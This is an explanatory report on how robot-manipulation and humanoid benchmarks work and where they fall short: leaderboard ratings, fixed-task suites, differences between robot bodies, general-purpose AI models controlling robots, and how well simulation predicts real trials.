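In June 2026, Spirit AI, a startup from Hangzhou, announced that its model Spirit v1.6 had scored 1,924 points on RoboArena, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which had led for two days, had 1,881, and another Nvidia project, DreamZero, had 1,763. If RoboArena uses the standard chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, Spirit's 43-point lead implies that it would beat Cosmos3-Nano-Policy about 56% of the time. Confirming an advantage this small from direct contests alone would take roughly 500 comparisons, nearly as many as in RoboArena's entire founding study.

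The same month, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen evidence of manipulation over the preceding weeks, partly thanks to warnings from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes the conduct in question, in which some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete their assigned evaluations. The maintainers afterwards marked models with few comparisons as "low-sample". Spirit's model was among those whose position was still uncertain, which reflects the amount of data, not the company's conduct.

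Evaluators may leave comparisons unfinished for innocent reasons, such as running out of time, but the ratings are distorted if they are more likely to abandon comparisons that are going badly for their own model. If a policy wins half of its comparisons and its team drops half of the losses before submitting them, the recorded win rate rises to 67%. That is worth about 120 points on the chess scale, almost three times Spirit's lead. RoboArena hides the policies' names, but a team that hosts its own model could in principle see from its server's traffic when someone is testing it. The central server also cancels comparisons that exceed a time limit, so that a crashed computer does not hold up the system, and this could remove abandoned losses too.

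A low-sample flag marks results based on little data, but it doesn't address selective data. The maintainers would need to count each team's unfinished comparisons or stop teams from evaluating their own models. Atreya and colleagues had already listed deliberately dishonest evaluators as an untested risk in their 2025 paper. They thought developers were less likely to optimise for the score while robots performed so poorly.

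### Suites with fixed tasks

Other projects keep the tasks the same for everyone. The most useful for tracking change is RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics company Dexmal runs with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten robots of four types that developers control over the internet, running the models on their own computers. The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. Each entry gets ten trials per task. Graders divide each task into stages worth ten points in total and deduct half a point for every retry.

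Yakefu and colleagues found that the person who sets out the objects can change the result. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks: people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had read only the instructions, and the models' own developers, who wanted a good score. The developers got better results. In one task, they had found positions for a box where the robot tended to succeed and kept using them, though the placement seemed random. RoboChallenge now has testers match the scene to an overlaid image, much as Toyota's operators do, and Yakefu and colleagues report more stable results than with the experienced testers.

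RoboChallenge's scores can show progress because they are success rates on unchanged tasks. When RoboChallenge opened in October 2025, the best entry was a version of π0.5 trained separately for each task, which succeeded in about 43% of trials. On the harder generalist track, where a model is trained on all of a robot's tasks at once, a version of π0.5 succeeded in only 18%. By June 2026, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) put Alibaba's model at 45% on that track, ahead of a model called DM0 at 37%.

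Each of these figures rests on 300 trials. Even if all the trials were independent, the gap between Alibaba's model and DM0 could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points. The rise from 18% to 45% is far too large to be chance, but part of it may reflect better preparation. Student volunteers prepared the launch entry with only about 50 demonstrations per task, although RoboChallenge offers up to 1,000. The organisers also cannot check what is running on a developer's computer. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that a user could enter separate models as one generalist, or even have a person help steer the robot. They rely on users' honesty and encourage them to publish their models and code.

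ManipulationNet is designed to make remote results harder to dispute. Researchers from Rice University and the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the project, which includes many other universities and companies. The organisers send identical kits of objects to participating laboratories, which may use any robot they like (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026). Software at each laboratory delivers the instructions during the test and sends the results to a central server, where evaluators apply the same metrics to every entry and a person validates the outcome. One track tests physical skills, and the other tests reasoning about language and images with easy movements. The tasks are short and increase in difficulty by steps, so they should not become too easy soon. Chen and colleagues describe a lasting record of robots' abilities as a long-term aim, so ManipulationNet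 cannot yet provide a trend or a top score to compare with RoboChallenge's.

RLWRLD, a company that develops robots with dexterous hands, promotes DexBench, which is based on the needs of customers in manufacturing, logistics and services. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, RLWRLD executives Ryu, Ahn and Cho say the company reduced thousands of observed tasks to 18 basic ones and about 80 representative cases. DexBench classifies each task by how hard the object is to perceive and control and by the kind of skill required. Lifting a box off a shelf needs one of DexBench's five kinds of skill, while seating an electrical connector needs all five.

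This approach could answer a factory manager's question better than a general leaderboard, because the manager could look up the tasks on the production line. Ryu and colleagues claim that their cases cover most manipulation work in the three sectors, but they publish no data to support this. They list endorsements from large companies, including Lotte and SK Telecom, but no test scores. DexBench remains a proposed measurement until independent testers publish results at regular intervals.

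Fixed tasks also let developers tune their models to the known scenes, a weakness that RoboArena avoids. Yakefu and colleagues recognise this risk, although they had not seen it happen in practice. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that researchers routinely treat success in one fixed setup as evidence of general ability.

### Why older models stay near the top

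The American robotics company Physical Intelligence described its model π0.5 in April 2025. More than a year later, π0.5 was still second on RoboLab, a simulated leaderboard that Nvidia runs. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* observes that older robot models keep their leaderboard places much longer than older language models. *MESA* (2026) compares methods by its own simulated results and by RoboArena's ratings, and finds π0.5 and π0-FAST the strongest of those methods on both.

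The best generalist score on RoboChallenge more than doubled in about eight months, and several newer models have overtaken π0.5. These results are evidence against the simplest explanation, slow progress. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports higher success rates than π0.5 on most of RoboChallenge's robots, though its evidence comes from the model's own developers.

Easy tasks may hide some of this progress. Most of RoboArena's tasks involve picking things up and putting them down, and π0.5 already succeeded up to 90% of the time on RoboChallenge's simplest pick-and-place tasks. A successor that raised the success rate from 90% to 95% would fail half as often. But if evaluators chose at random whenever both robots succeeded or both failed, it would win only 52.5% of comparisons, a gain of about 17 points on the chess scale. On harder tasks, an improvement from 20% to 45% would be worth about 89 points.

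That can't be the full explanation, because π0.5 also does relatively well on hard tests. RoboDojo (Chen et al., 2026) combines simulated and real-robot tasks and has a public leaderboard. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports that π0.5 finished 17% of its trials on RoboDojo's real robots, against about 5% for InternVLA-A1 and 4% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. A better model could score much higher on those tasks.

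π0.5 probably leads partly because Physical Intelligence trained it on tens of thousands of hours of high-quality recordings from real robots, which many newer competitors have not been able to collect. If so, a company that collects much more of this data could quickly overtake the current leaders.

The best models may also be missing from the leaderboards. RoboArena's first pool contained only public policies that worked on its Franka arm, so it did not include Google's Gemini Robotics, for example. A company that builds policies for its own humanoid would have to adapt one to a different body before entering. The top entry on any of these leaderboards is therefore a lower bound on what the best robots can do, and a company could make a large advance on its own machines without changing any public score.

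## How the robot's body changes the score

RoboArena ranks policies on one kind of arm. The same policies might rank differently on a cheaper arm, a two-armed station or a humanoid, because a success rate depends on both the policy and the robot's body. An observer who attributes it to the policy alone could mistake a better gripper for better software, or assume that an advance on one robot carries over to all the others.

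### Joints, cameras, speed and heat

An arm generally needs six joints to put its gripper at a given point and angle, because it has to control three quantities for position and three for orientation. The SO-101, a low-cost arm, has five joints plus its gripper, so it can't make some grasps however good its policy is. The Franka arm has seven, and the extra joint lets it swing its elbow around an obstacle while the gripper stays still. Both have simple grippers that a policy controls with a single number. A hand with separate fingers can hold more kinds of objects, but its policy has to get many more numbers right at every step.

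Cameras determine what the policy can see. A standard Franka station has two cameras beside the arm and one on the wrist. An SO-101 station usually has only one beside the arm, so the arm can more easily block the view of the object it is reaching for. The PhAIL tests showed that a policy's score can also depend on which side the outside camera is on.

The control rate is the number of commands a robot receives each second. An arm bolted to a table can stay still between commands, but a legged robot falls over if it waits too long. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that real-time control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. Large language models currently produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused their simulator while the models worked out each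 command, so their results for direct control of legged robots are an upper limit on real-time performance.

Overheating also limits what a robot can do, but it is easier to miss. The motors of the Unitree G1, a Chinese robot and one of the most common humanoids in the world, overheat. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) quotes researchers who built a system that makes a humanoid copy a person's movements. They wrote in 2025 that the humanoid's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous operation, especially when it crouched. If it ran too long, it shut down and collapsed. Reyk Knuhtsen of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a light box for about five minutes and then had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. He estimated that it can now work for five to 15 minutes before resting for ten.

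By those estimates, the share of time a G1 can work has risen from roughly 10% to somewhere between 33% and 60%. Success rates would not show this improvement, because robot trials usually last a few minutes at most and the motors can cool while someone resets the scene. A simulator that doesn't model motor temperature can't show the problem either, though a factory manager would notice it within the first hour. Understanding AI leaves open whether other humanoids have the same weakness, since Unitree builds cheaply and researchers know its robots better than its competitors'.

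Even robots of the same design can give different results. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, describes an experiment in which researchers ran five learning methods "identically" in two laboratories, and performance varied by about 20%. Comparisons of different robots in different places include some of this variation.

### Eight systems on four robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on four robots: the SO-101, the Franka, the two-armed Bimanual-YAM station, and the G1 with simple grippers in place of hands. It tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models between September 17 and October 28, 2026. The trials took place at sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, parks, food courts, homes and factories. Paid full-time operators ran them, which should leave fewer evaluations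 unfinished than RoboArena had with volunteers.

The study has two tracks. In the Open Track, an operator invents a task with whatever objects are at hand, and two anonymous systems attempt it one after the other without training for that task. Operators made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites. In the Fine-tune Track, each of the five models learns a set task from the same 100 demonstrations and then attempts it 25 times. This track has 20 tasks, five for each of four robots. Graders record both success and progress, which is the share of a task's criteria that the robot met.

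The table gives average progress in the Fine-tune Track, with each policy's rank on that robot in brackets.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4% (2) | 91.2% (1) | 97.2% (1) | 16.3% (4) | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0% (1) | 56.4% (4) | 52.6% (4) | 22.7% (2) | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8% (3) | 78.2% (2) | 72.1% (3) | 19.8% (3) | 11 |
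| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2% (5) | 59.4% (3) | 48.3% (5) | 23.2% (1) | 14 |
| G0.5 | 58.8% (4) | 44.8% (5) | 89.1% (2) | 13.3% (5) | 16 |

Nguyen and colleagues summarise how well the four rankings agree with Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. With m rankings of n items, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S measures how far the sums of ranks are from their average. Here the average is 12, and S = (8 − 12)² + (11 − 12)² + (11 − 12)² + (14 − 12)² + (16 − 12)² = 38. If all four robots had produced the same ranking, the sums would have been 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and S would have been 160, the largest possible value. W is the ratio of the two, 38/160, or 0.24.

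Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four robots, because some policies' rank sums come out higher than others by chance. The observed agreement is therefore no better than random ordering would produce. But with only four rankings of five policies, W would have to reach about 0.55 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the test could easily miss real but moderate agreement. Leaving out the G1, on which every policy did badly, raises W to 0.51, against an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings.

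The robots also had different tasks, which might explain why the policy rankings disagreed. As a rough check, the same formula can be applied to the paper's results for the five tasks on each robot. W is then 0.80 for the SO-101, 0.73 for the Bimanual-YAM, 0.45 for the Franka and 0.06 for the G1, where unrelated rankings would average 0.20. On the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM, the policies kept much the same order from task to task, but the order differed from one robot to the next. This suggests that something about each robot's setup affected the rankings, though not necessarily its mechanics, because each robot also had its own test sites and demonstrations.

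### Separating the policy from the body

Two policies and two robots are enough to show how the effects combine. On the SO-101, GR00T made 89.0% progress and π0.5 made 85.4%. On the Franka, GR00T made 56.4% and π0.5 made 91.2%. Each score can be written as

score = overall average + policy effect + body effect + interaction.

The overall average is 80.5. GR00T averages 72.7 across the two robots, so its policy effect is −7.8 and π0.5's is +7.8. The SO-101 averages 87.2 across the two policies, so its body effect is +6.7 and the Franka's is −6.7. If only these two effects mattered, GR00T would score 80.5 − 7.8 + 6.7 = 79.4 on the SO-101. It actually scored 89.0, and the extra 9.6 points are the interaction. The interaction is also +9.6 for π0.5 on the Franka, and it is −9.6 for the other two pairings.

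The interaction between model and robot is thus larger than either of the other effects. π0.5 leads by 15.6 points on average, but it trails by 3.6 points on one robot and leads by 34.8 on the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the 9.6-point interaction, since its margin of error is about 2.5 points if the trials are independent.

In this example, "body" covers everything that differed between the two setups, including the tasks. The Franka's tasks included closing a laptop and opening a drawer, while the SO-101 stacked bowls and stood a bottle upright. Nguyen and colleagues also trained GR00T differently on the SO-101, where they followed the default recipe, which leaves the vision and language part of the network unchanged. On the other robots they retrained the whole model. This difference in training may partly explain GR00T's good result on the SO-101.

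To isolate the body's effect on the score, testers would need to give every robot the same tasks. This need not take more trials. The Fine-tune Track planned 2,500 trials, with five policies each attempting 20 tasks 25 times. Using five shared tasks on each of four robots would take the same number, but the tasks would have to be simple enough for one arm and within reach of a humanoid.

### No finished tasks on the humanoid

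None of the five policies completed any of the G1's tasks in 625 trials, 125 per policy. The tasks included folding a towel, carrying a box to a table and loading a washing machine. If the trials are independent, 125 failures rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 2.4% for a single policy on these tasks.

Average progress still ranged from 13.3% for G0.5 to 23.2% for LingBot-VLA v2. These figures slightly overstate the robots' ability. For example, the criteria for putting a plate in a rack are walking forward, picking up the plate, switching hands, turning around and placing the plate, so a robot that only walks forward scores 20%. The gap between the best and worst policies is about half of one criterion per task. Progress scores are useful here mainly because they can show improvement before a robot first completes a task.

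### Rankings with and without practice

The robot models rank very differently in the two tracks. On the Franka, π0.5 was last of the five in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. Of the ten pairs of models, four were in the same order in both tracks on the SO-101, three on the Franka and six on the Bimanual-YAM. Unrelated rankings would agree on five pairs on average.

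Part of this may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues split the test sites into random halves and ranked all eight systems on each, the halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the Bimanual-YAM, but only 59% for the SO-101, where chance would give 50%. The models' starting points also differed. In the Open Track, each robot model had already trained on a general dataset for the robot in question, which for the SO-101 and Bimanual-YAM came from the MolmoAct2 project. MolmoAct2 led the other robot models in all six categories of Open Track tasks. Several people worked on both RoboColosseum and MolmoAct2, so an outside replication would be especially valuable.

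Still, a company that buys a robot for one job will normally train it on that job, and the Open Track ranking seems to be a poor guide to which model would do best after that training.

### Choosing which systems to compare

Operators can save trials by comparing the pairs whose order is least certain. RoboColosseum's system takes a method from Chatbot Arena and chooses a pair with a probability proportional to

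√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of times the pair has already met and v is the estimated variance of the result. The expression is the amount by which one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same variance, an extra comparison is worth about 30 times as much for a pair that has met ten times as for one that has met 100 times.

With this method, 400 to 500 comparisons reproduced about 90% of the pair orderings in the full ranking, which used all 5,699 comparisons. Choosing pairs uniformly took about 1,000 to do the same. At five minutes per trial and two trials per comparison, the method saves more than 80 hours. Agreement with the full ranking doesn't show that the ranking itself is correct.

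RoboColosseum also improves on plain wins and losses by basing its main rating on a model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. When both systems succeed or both fail, the result helps the model estimate how hard the task was, whereas Bradley-Terry ratings get no information from it. Operators also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, which gives the model a starting estimate. The ratings could show absolute progress if a "5" meant the same thing every year, but operators may well start to rate a task as easier once robots can do it.

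### General-purpose AI models at the controls

The three general-purpose models in the Open Track were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Nguyen and colleagues used them without demonstrations or further training. A text prompt described the robot's joints, gripper, cameras and workspace. At each step, the model received camera images, joint readings and the instruction, and replied with target positions for the joints. Software then moved the arm to those positions at a limited speed and sent new images. The model could send at most 30 replies per attempt, and the system discarded any reply that took longer than two minutes.

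In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a robot model, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the robot model in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12.1 and 11.0 points more progress than the robot models, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success-based rating on the Franka, and Claude Opus 5.5 on the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM.

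Both groups failed most of the time. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any task category. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. The general-purpose models did not enter the Fine-tune Track, so the study doesn't compare them with a robot model fine-tuned for the task. The finding that they rival specialised robot models therefore applies to unfamiliar tasks that neither group can do reliably. Operators also probably recognised the general-purpose models, because the arm stops to wait for each reply instead of moving continuously.

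The mix of tasks matters as well. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulated leaderboard, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. A few more precision tasks might have changed the winner. RoboDojo now scores such agents separately. (So does *RoboColiseum* (2026), a separate project with a nearly identical name.)

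The software between the model and the robot can matter as much as the model. Berman and colleagues tested language models on simulated kitchen tasks. The models succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time when they directed the robot arm's movements themselves. They did much better when they supervised a pretrained robot policy, although usually not as well as that policy did on its own.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a physical test by the evaluator Robocurve in which robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. New control software let OpenAI's Astra model send several commands at once instead of pausing for a fresh reply after each. With the same model, successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

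A new model can also raise the score on an unchanged robot. The same article covers a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, in which nine general-purpose models wrote code to direct a simulated G1 while a separate controller kept it balanced. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0.

A new general-purpose model could make robots more capable without anyone running a robotics project. A specialised policy usually needs new demonstrations for each new body, whereas a general-purpose model needs only a description of the robot and software that sends images to the model and commands to the robot. Once that software exists, a user can swap in a newer model, and any improvement in its vision or planning becomes available on every robot connected this way. Someone monitoring only robotics companies would miss the cause of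 these improvements.

There are limits to how far this could go at present. In the simulated G1 test, the models put no laundry into the washing machine and only five dishes into the rack in 90 trials, mainly because they grasped objects badly. Each attempt at the bottle task cost about $13 in AI processing with the better software and $164 without it. Berman and colleagues found that no model could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the ground by controlling it without a pretrained policy. But the composite score across robots and tasks in their study rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, so these limits may not last.

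### Tests that any robot can take

In some tests, each team brings its own robot to do the same physical tasks. The best known for humanoids is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the U.S. military's research agency held in 2015. Its eight tasks imitated work at a disaster site and included driving a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. The winning robot, from the South Korean institute KAIST, scored well partly because its body let it kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking.

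The challenge allowed teleoperation. Boston Engineering's (2022) report on how people and robots worked together there describes the entrants as semi-autonomous, with a human operator in the loop, and attributes success partly to the operators' technique and training. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Will Achieve a Major Milestone This Month* (2025) notes that only one robot attempted every task without falling or needing physical help. That robot's team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that reducing operator errors was the cheapest way to improve performance. A score in the challenge therefore reflects the body, the software and the operators together.

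Teleoperation can also help to separate those parts, if testers report it openly. In the PhAIL tests, people worked about four times more slowly when steering the robot arm than with their own hands, because of the arm and its controls. The best policy was about five times slower than the people steering the arm, and that further loss comes from the policy. A policy that matched a human operator would still work at only about a quarter of human speed on this arm.

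The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which designed the DARPA tests, considers them the last time anyone rigorously compared humanoids. Robots have since raced in Beijing, where the best time over 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 in 2026, but a sprint doesn't test their hands. In April 2026, NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposed a compact set of tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do. They cover four areas:

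- basic movement and handling of objects
- doing both at once
- working in confined spaces
- simple reasoning about a task and its surroundings

Most of the tasks and their measurements come from test methods that NIST has already standardised. NIST plans to build a limited number of test rigs, give them to U.S. manufacturers and regional test centres, and publish the designs so others can build their own. Manufacturers could run the tests themselves or send their robots to a test centre.

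NIST's benchmark is still a proposal. In its description, last updated on April 23, 2026, NIST asks manufacturers whether the tasks are the right ones and whether they would take part, and it gives no scores. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who says there is still no agreed way to measure what any humanoid can do and that marketing videos have filled the gap. In Germany, the Fraunhofer IPA research institute has already applied its own benchmark to a G1. According to *Misst Fraunhofer humanoide Roboter?*, the benchmark's six criteria include energy efficiency, safety and cybersecurity, so it assesses suitability for industry more than skill.

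NIST's description of the humanoid benchmark doesn't mention teleoperation. A reader commenting on the newsletter Robots and Startups praised the design for allowing it while scoring autonomy separately. That rule would be sensible, but the comment is weak evidence that NIST has adopted it. An earlier NIST protocol, in which robot arms take apart a board of components, voids any trial in which a person intervenes, even remotely.

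The plan to publish only combined results may be a bigger drawback for anyone monitoring progress. Manufacturers would share their data with NIST under agreements that protect their intellectual property, and NIST would report the state of the art across all of them. If the mix of participants changed between rounds, outsiders could not tell whether the robots had improved or better manufacturers had joined.

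## Simulation as a substitute for real trials

Laboratories would need fewer test rigs and operators if they could run trials in simulation instead. A simulated robot doesn't wear out, nobody has to reset the scene by hand, and every policy can start from exactly the same conditions. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. On one consumer graphics card, it runs about seven times faster than the real trials. With enough computers, someone monitoring progress could repeat a large test every week. The results would be useful only if the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a real robot, were small or at least predictable.

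### How a computer runs a trial

A simulator stores the position and speed of every object and robot joint, along with the objects' shapes, weights and friction. From this record it draws the images that the robot's cameras would see. The policy receives the images and joint angles, as it would on a real robot, and outputs a target position for the arm. A controller then calculates how hard each motor should push, typically with

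push = K_p × (target angle − current angle) − K_d × (joint speed).

K_p, the stiffness, determines how strongly the motor pulls towards the target, and K_d, the damping, keeps the arm from overshooting.

Next, the physics engine moves the scene forward by about two thousandths of a second. It finds the surfaces that touch, calculates the forces between them and updates the record. In SIMPLER, the policy chooses an action three to five times a second, so the engine takes between 100 and about 170 steps per action. The cycle repeats until the cup is on the shelf or the time runs out. The record includes the cup's exact position, so the program can score the trial without a human judge.

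### Where a simulated trial departs from a real one

Contact is the hardest part of a simulation to get right. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 300-gram cup with 5 newtons on each side. Gravity pulls the cup down with about 2.9 newtons, and friction can hold it up with at most 2 × 5 × μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient. The cup stays in the grip only if μ is above about 0.29. If the simulator assumes μ is 0.35 and the real glaze has 0.25, the robot will lift the cup every time in simulation but never in reality.

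Testers rarely know such values precisely. Li and colleagues chose friction coefficients based on each object's material, and *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept its simulator's default contact settings.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because a towel can bend at every point, whereas six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated copy of their *AutoEval* test station but left out the cloth-folding task because the simulator SIMPLER runs on could not model soft objects.

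Small differences in the camera images can also ruin a policy's performance. Octo-Base, one of the policies in the SIMPLER study, never succeeded at a task when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after Li and colleagues matched the colours to the real arm. To see whether the weakness also appeared outside simulation, they wrapped the real robot in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance dropped more than that of RT-1-X, which had also been steadier in simulation.

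Real sensors are noisy, and real cameras and motors respond with a delay. Simulators leave out both the noise and the delay unless someone adds them. A simulator can also be paused while a slow model computes the next command, as in Anthropic's tests of legged robots, but in a real trial objects would keep moving during that time.

Walking and navigation carry over from simulation to real robots better than manipulation does. A walking robot mostly touches only the ground. Developers can randomly vary the ground's friction and the robot's weight during simulated training (domain randomisation), so the policy learns to cope with whatever the real values are. If a foot slips a little, the next step can correct it. A robot navigating a building is meant to avoid touching anything, so its simulator mainly needs accurate geometry and images. But a robot that handles an object changes the scene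 with every contact. If a finger arrives two millimetres off and topples a cup, all the remaining steps start from a different situation.

This success mostly concerns policies that were trained in simulation and then moved to a real robot. Using simulation to test a policy trained on real recordings poses the opposite problem, because its training included no simulated images.

### Correlation and ranking

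To judge a simulator, Li and colleagues run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compare the results with two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation r, which shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²),

where R_i and S_i are policy i's real and simulated success rates, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages. A perfect straight-line relationship gives 1.

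The second is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which Li and colleagues introduced:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × v_ij,

where N is the number of policies and v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the worst mistake in its ranking, measured by how far apart the two policies really are. It then averages these mistakes, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

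The following example applies both measures to five policies and two simulators.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| E | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| r | | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| MMRV | | 0.02 | 0.20 |

For Simulator 1, the numerator of r is 2,075 and the two sums of squares are 2,680 and 1,650 (all in squared percentage points), so r = 2,075 / √(2,680 × 1,650) = 0.99. The simulator swaps the order of only C and D, which differ by 5 points in real trials. C and D each contribute 0.05 and the others contribute 0, so averaging over all five gives an MMRV of 0.10 / 5 = 0.02.

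Simulator 2 ranks E, the best policy, below C and D. The largest ranking error is 0.35 for E, 0.35 for C, 0.30 for D and 0 for the other two policies, which gives an MMRV of 1.00 / 5 = 0.20.

Neither measure shows whether simulated success rates match real ones. If a simulator reported exactly half of every real success rate, r would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to help developers choose between policies. Someone monitoring whether robots have reached 90% reliability can't tell from a simulated score, however high the correlation.

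The correlation also depends on which policies the testers include. Policies that range from very poor to excellent easily produce a high r, but when the policies are similar, chance results in a few real trials can change r completely. MMRV is less sensitive to chance because it gives little weight to ranking swaps between nearly equal policies.

### Matching the simulator to a real laboratory

For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues replayed recorded robot movements and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the same path. They pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. With six policies on Google's robot, r averaged 0.92 and MMRV averaged 0.056. A common shortcut, which measures how closely a policy's outputs match recorded human actions, had an r of only 0.31.

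Three of those six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning. This guaranteed a wide range of ability and made a high correlation easier to reach.

The simulated images had to match the real ones throughout the scene. In an experiment with three policies opening and closing drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. Matching the background and the drawer but not the robot arm worsened it to 0.142, and matching all three lowered it to 0.050. A simulator that looks more realistic to a person may therefore predict real performance less well.

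A pasted background works only if the camera stays still, and most current policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. Jain and colleagues therefore rebuild the whole scene in three dimensions. Someone films it for two to five minutes. Then, in a method called Gaussian splatting, software represents the scene as many tiny coloured disks and adjusts their positions, colours and transparency until they reproduce the video from every angle. The software also derives solid surfaces for the physics engine, and a generative model builds the loose objects from photographs. Creating a new scene takes less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

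Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes from two universities in simulation, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting a roll of tape into a container. Each policy made 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per scene, and graders scored how far it got. The correlation (r) between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81.

To get these results, Jain and colleagues first trained each policy briefly on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations, with the simulated ones taken from 15 other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much of this training lowered it again. PolaRiS therefore tests a slightly altered copy of each policy, and it works only if the tester can retrain the policy.

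To find the cause of the remaining gap, the researchers ran a real robot with part of the process simulated. When they simulated the arm's movements but kept real images, performance did not drop. When they showed the policy simulated images while the arm moved for real, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. They concluded that the images were the main problem. But they also simulated the objects in the second experiment, so poor contact physics may explain part of the drop. The first experiment used real objects, so it did not test simulated contact.

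### Learned video models as simulators

Some developers replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next camera images from the robot's commands. Such a model needs no friction coefficients and could in principle learn how cloth or water behaves. Jain and colleagues tested one, the open-source Ctrl-World, by running the policies inside its predicted video and having people score the results. The video often showed implausible events when the robot touched an object, and the resulting scores clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22.

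That is one open model from 2025. Jain and colleagues note that other researchers, including Google with its Gemini Robotics policies, have reported promising results in narrower settings. A newer model might do much better, but anyone who wants to rely on it would have to show this with real trials, as with any other simulator.

### How much a handful of policies can show

PolaRiS's main results cover four policies, and an appendix lists a fifth, a variant of π0. If a study of four policies finds r = 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to almost 1. With five policies, it starts at about 0.09. These intervals are rough for so few policies, but the uncertainty is clearly very large. The six scenes show that the result holds in several places, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about other policies much, because the same policies appear in every scene.

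The four policies are also closely related. All come from papers by Physical Intelligence, where three *PolaRiS* authors work. One of the policies, PaliGemma-binning, appears to be RoboArena's weak PG-Bin model, which may have raised the correlation in *PolaRiS* as it did in RoboArena.

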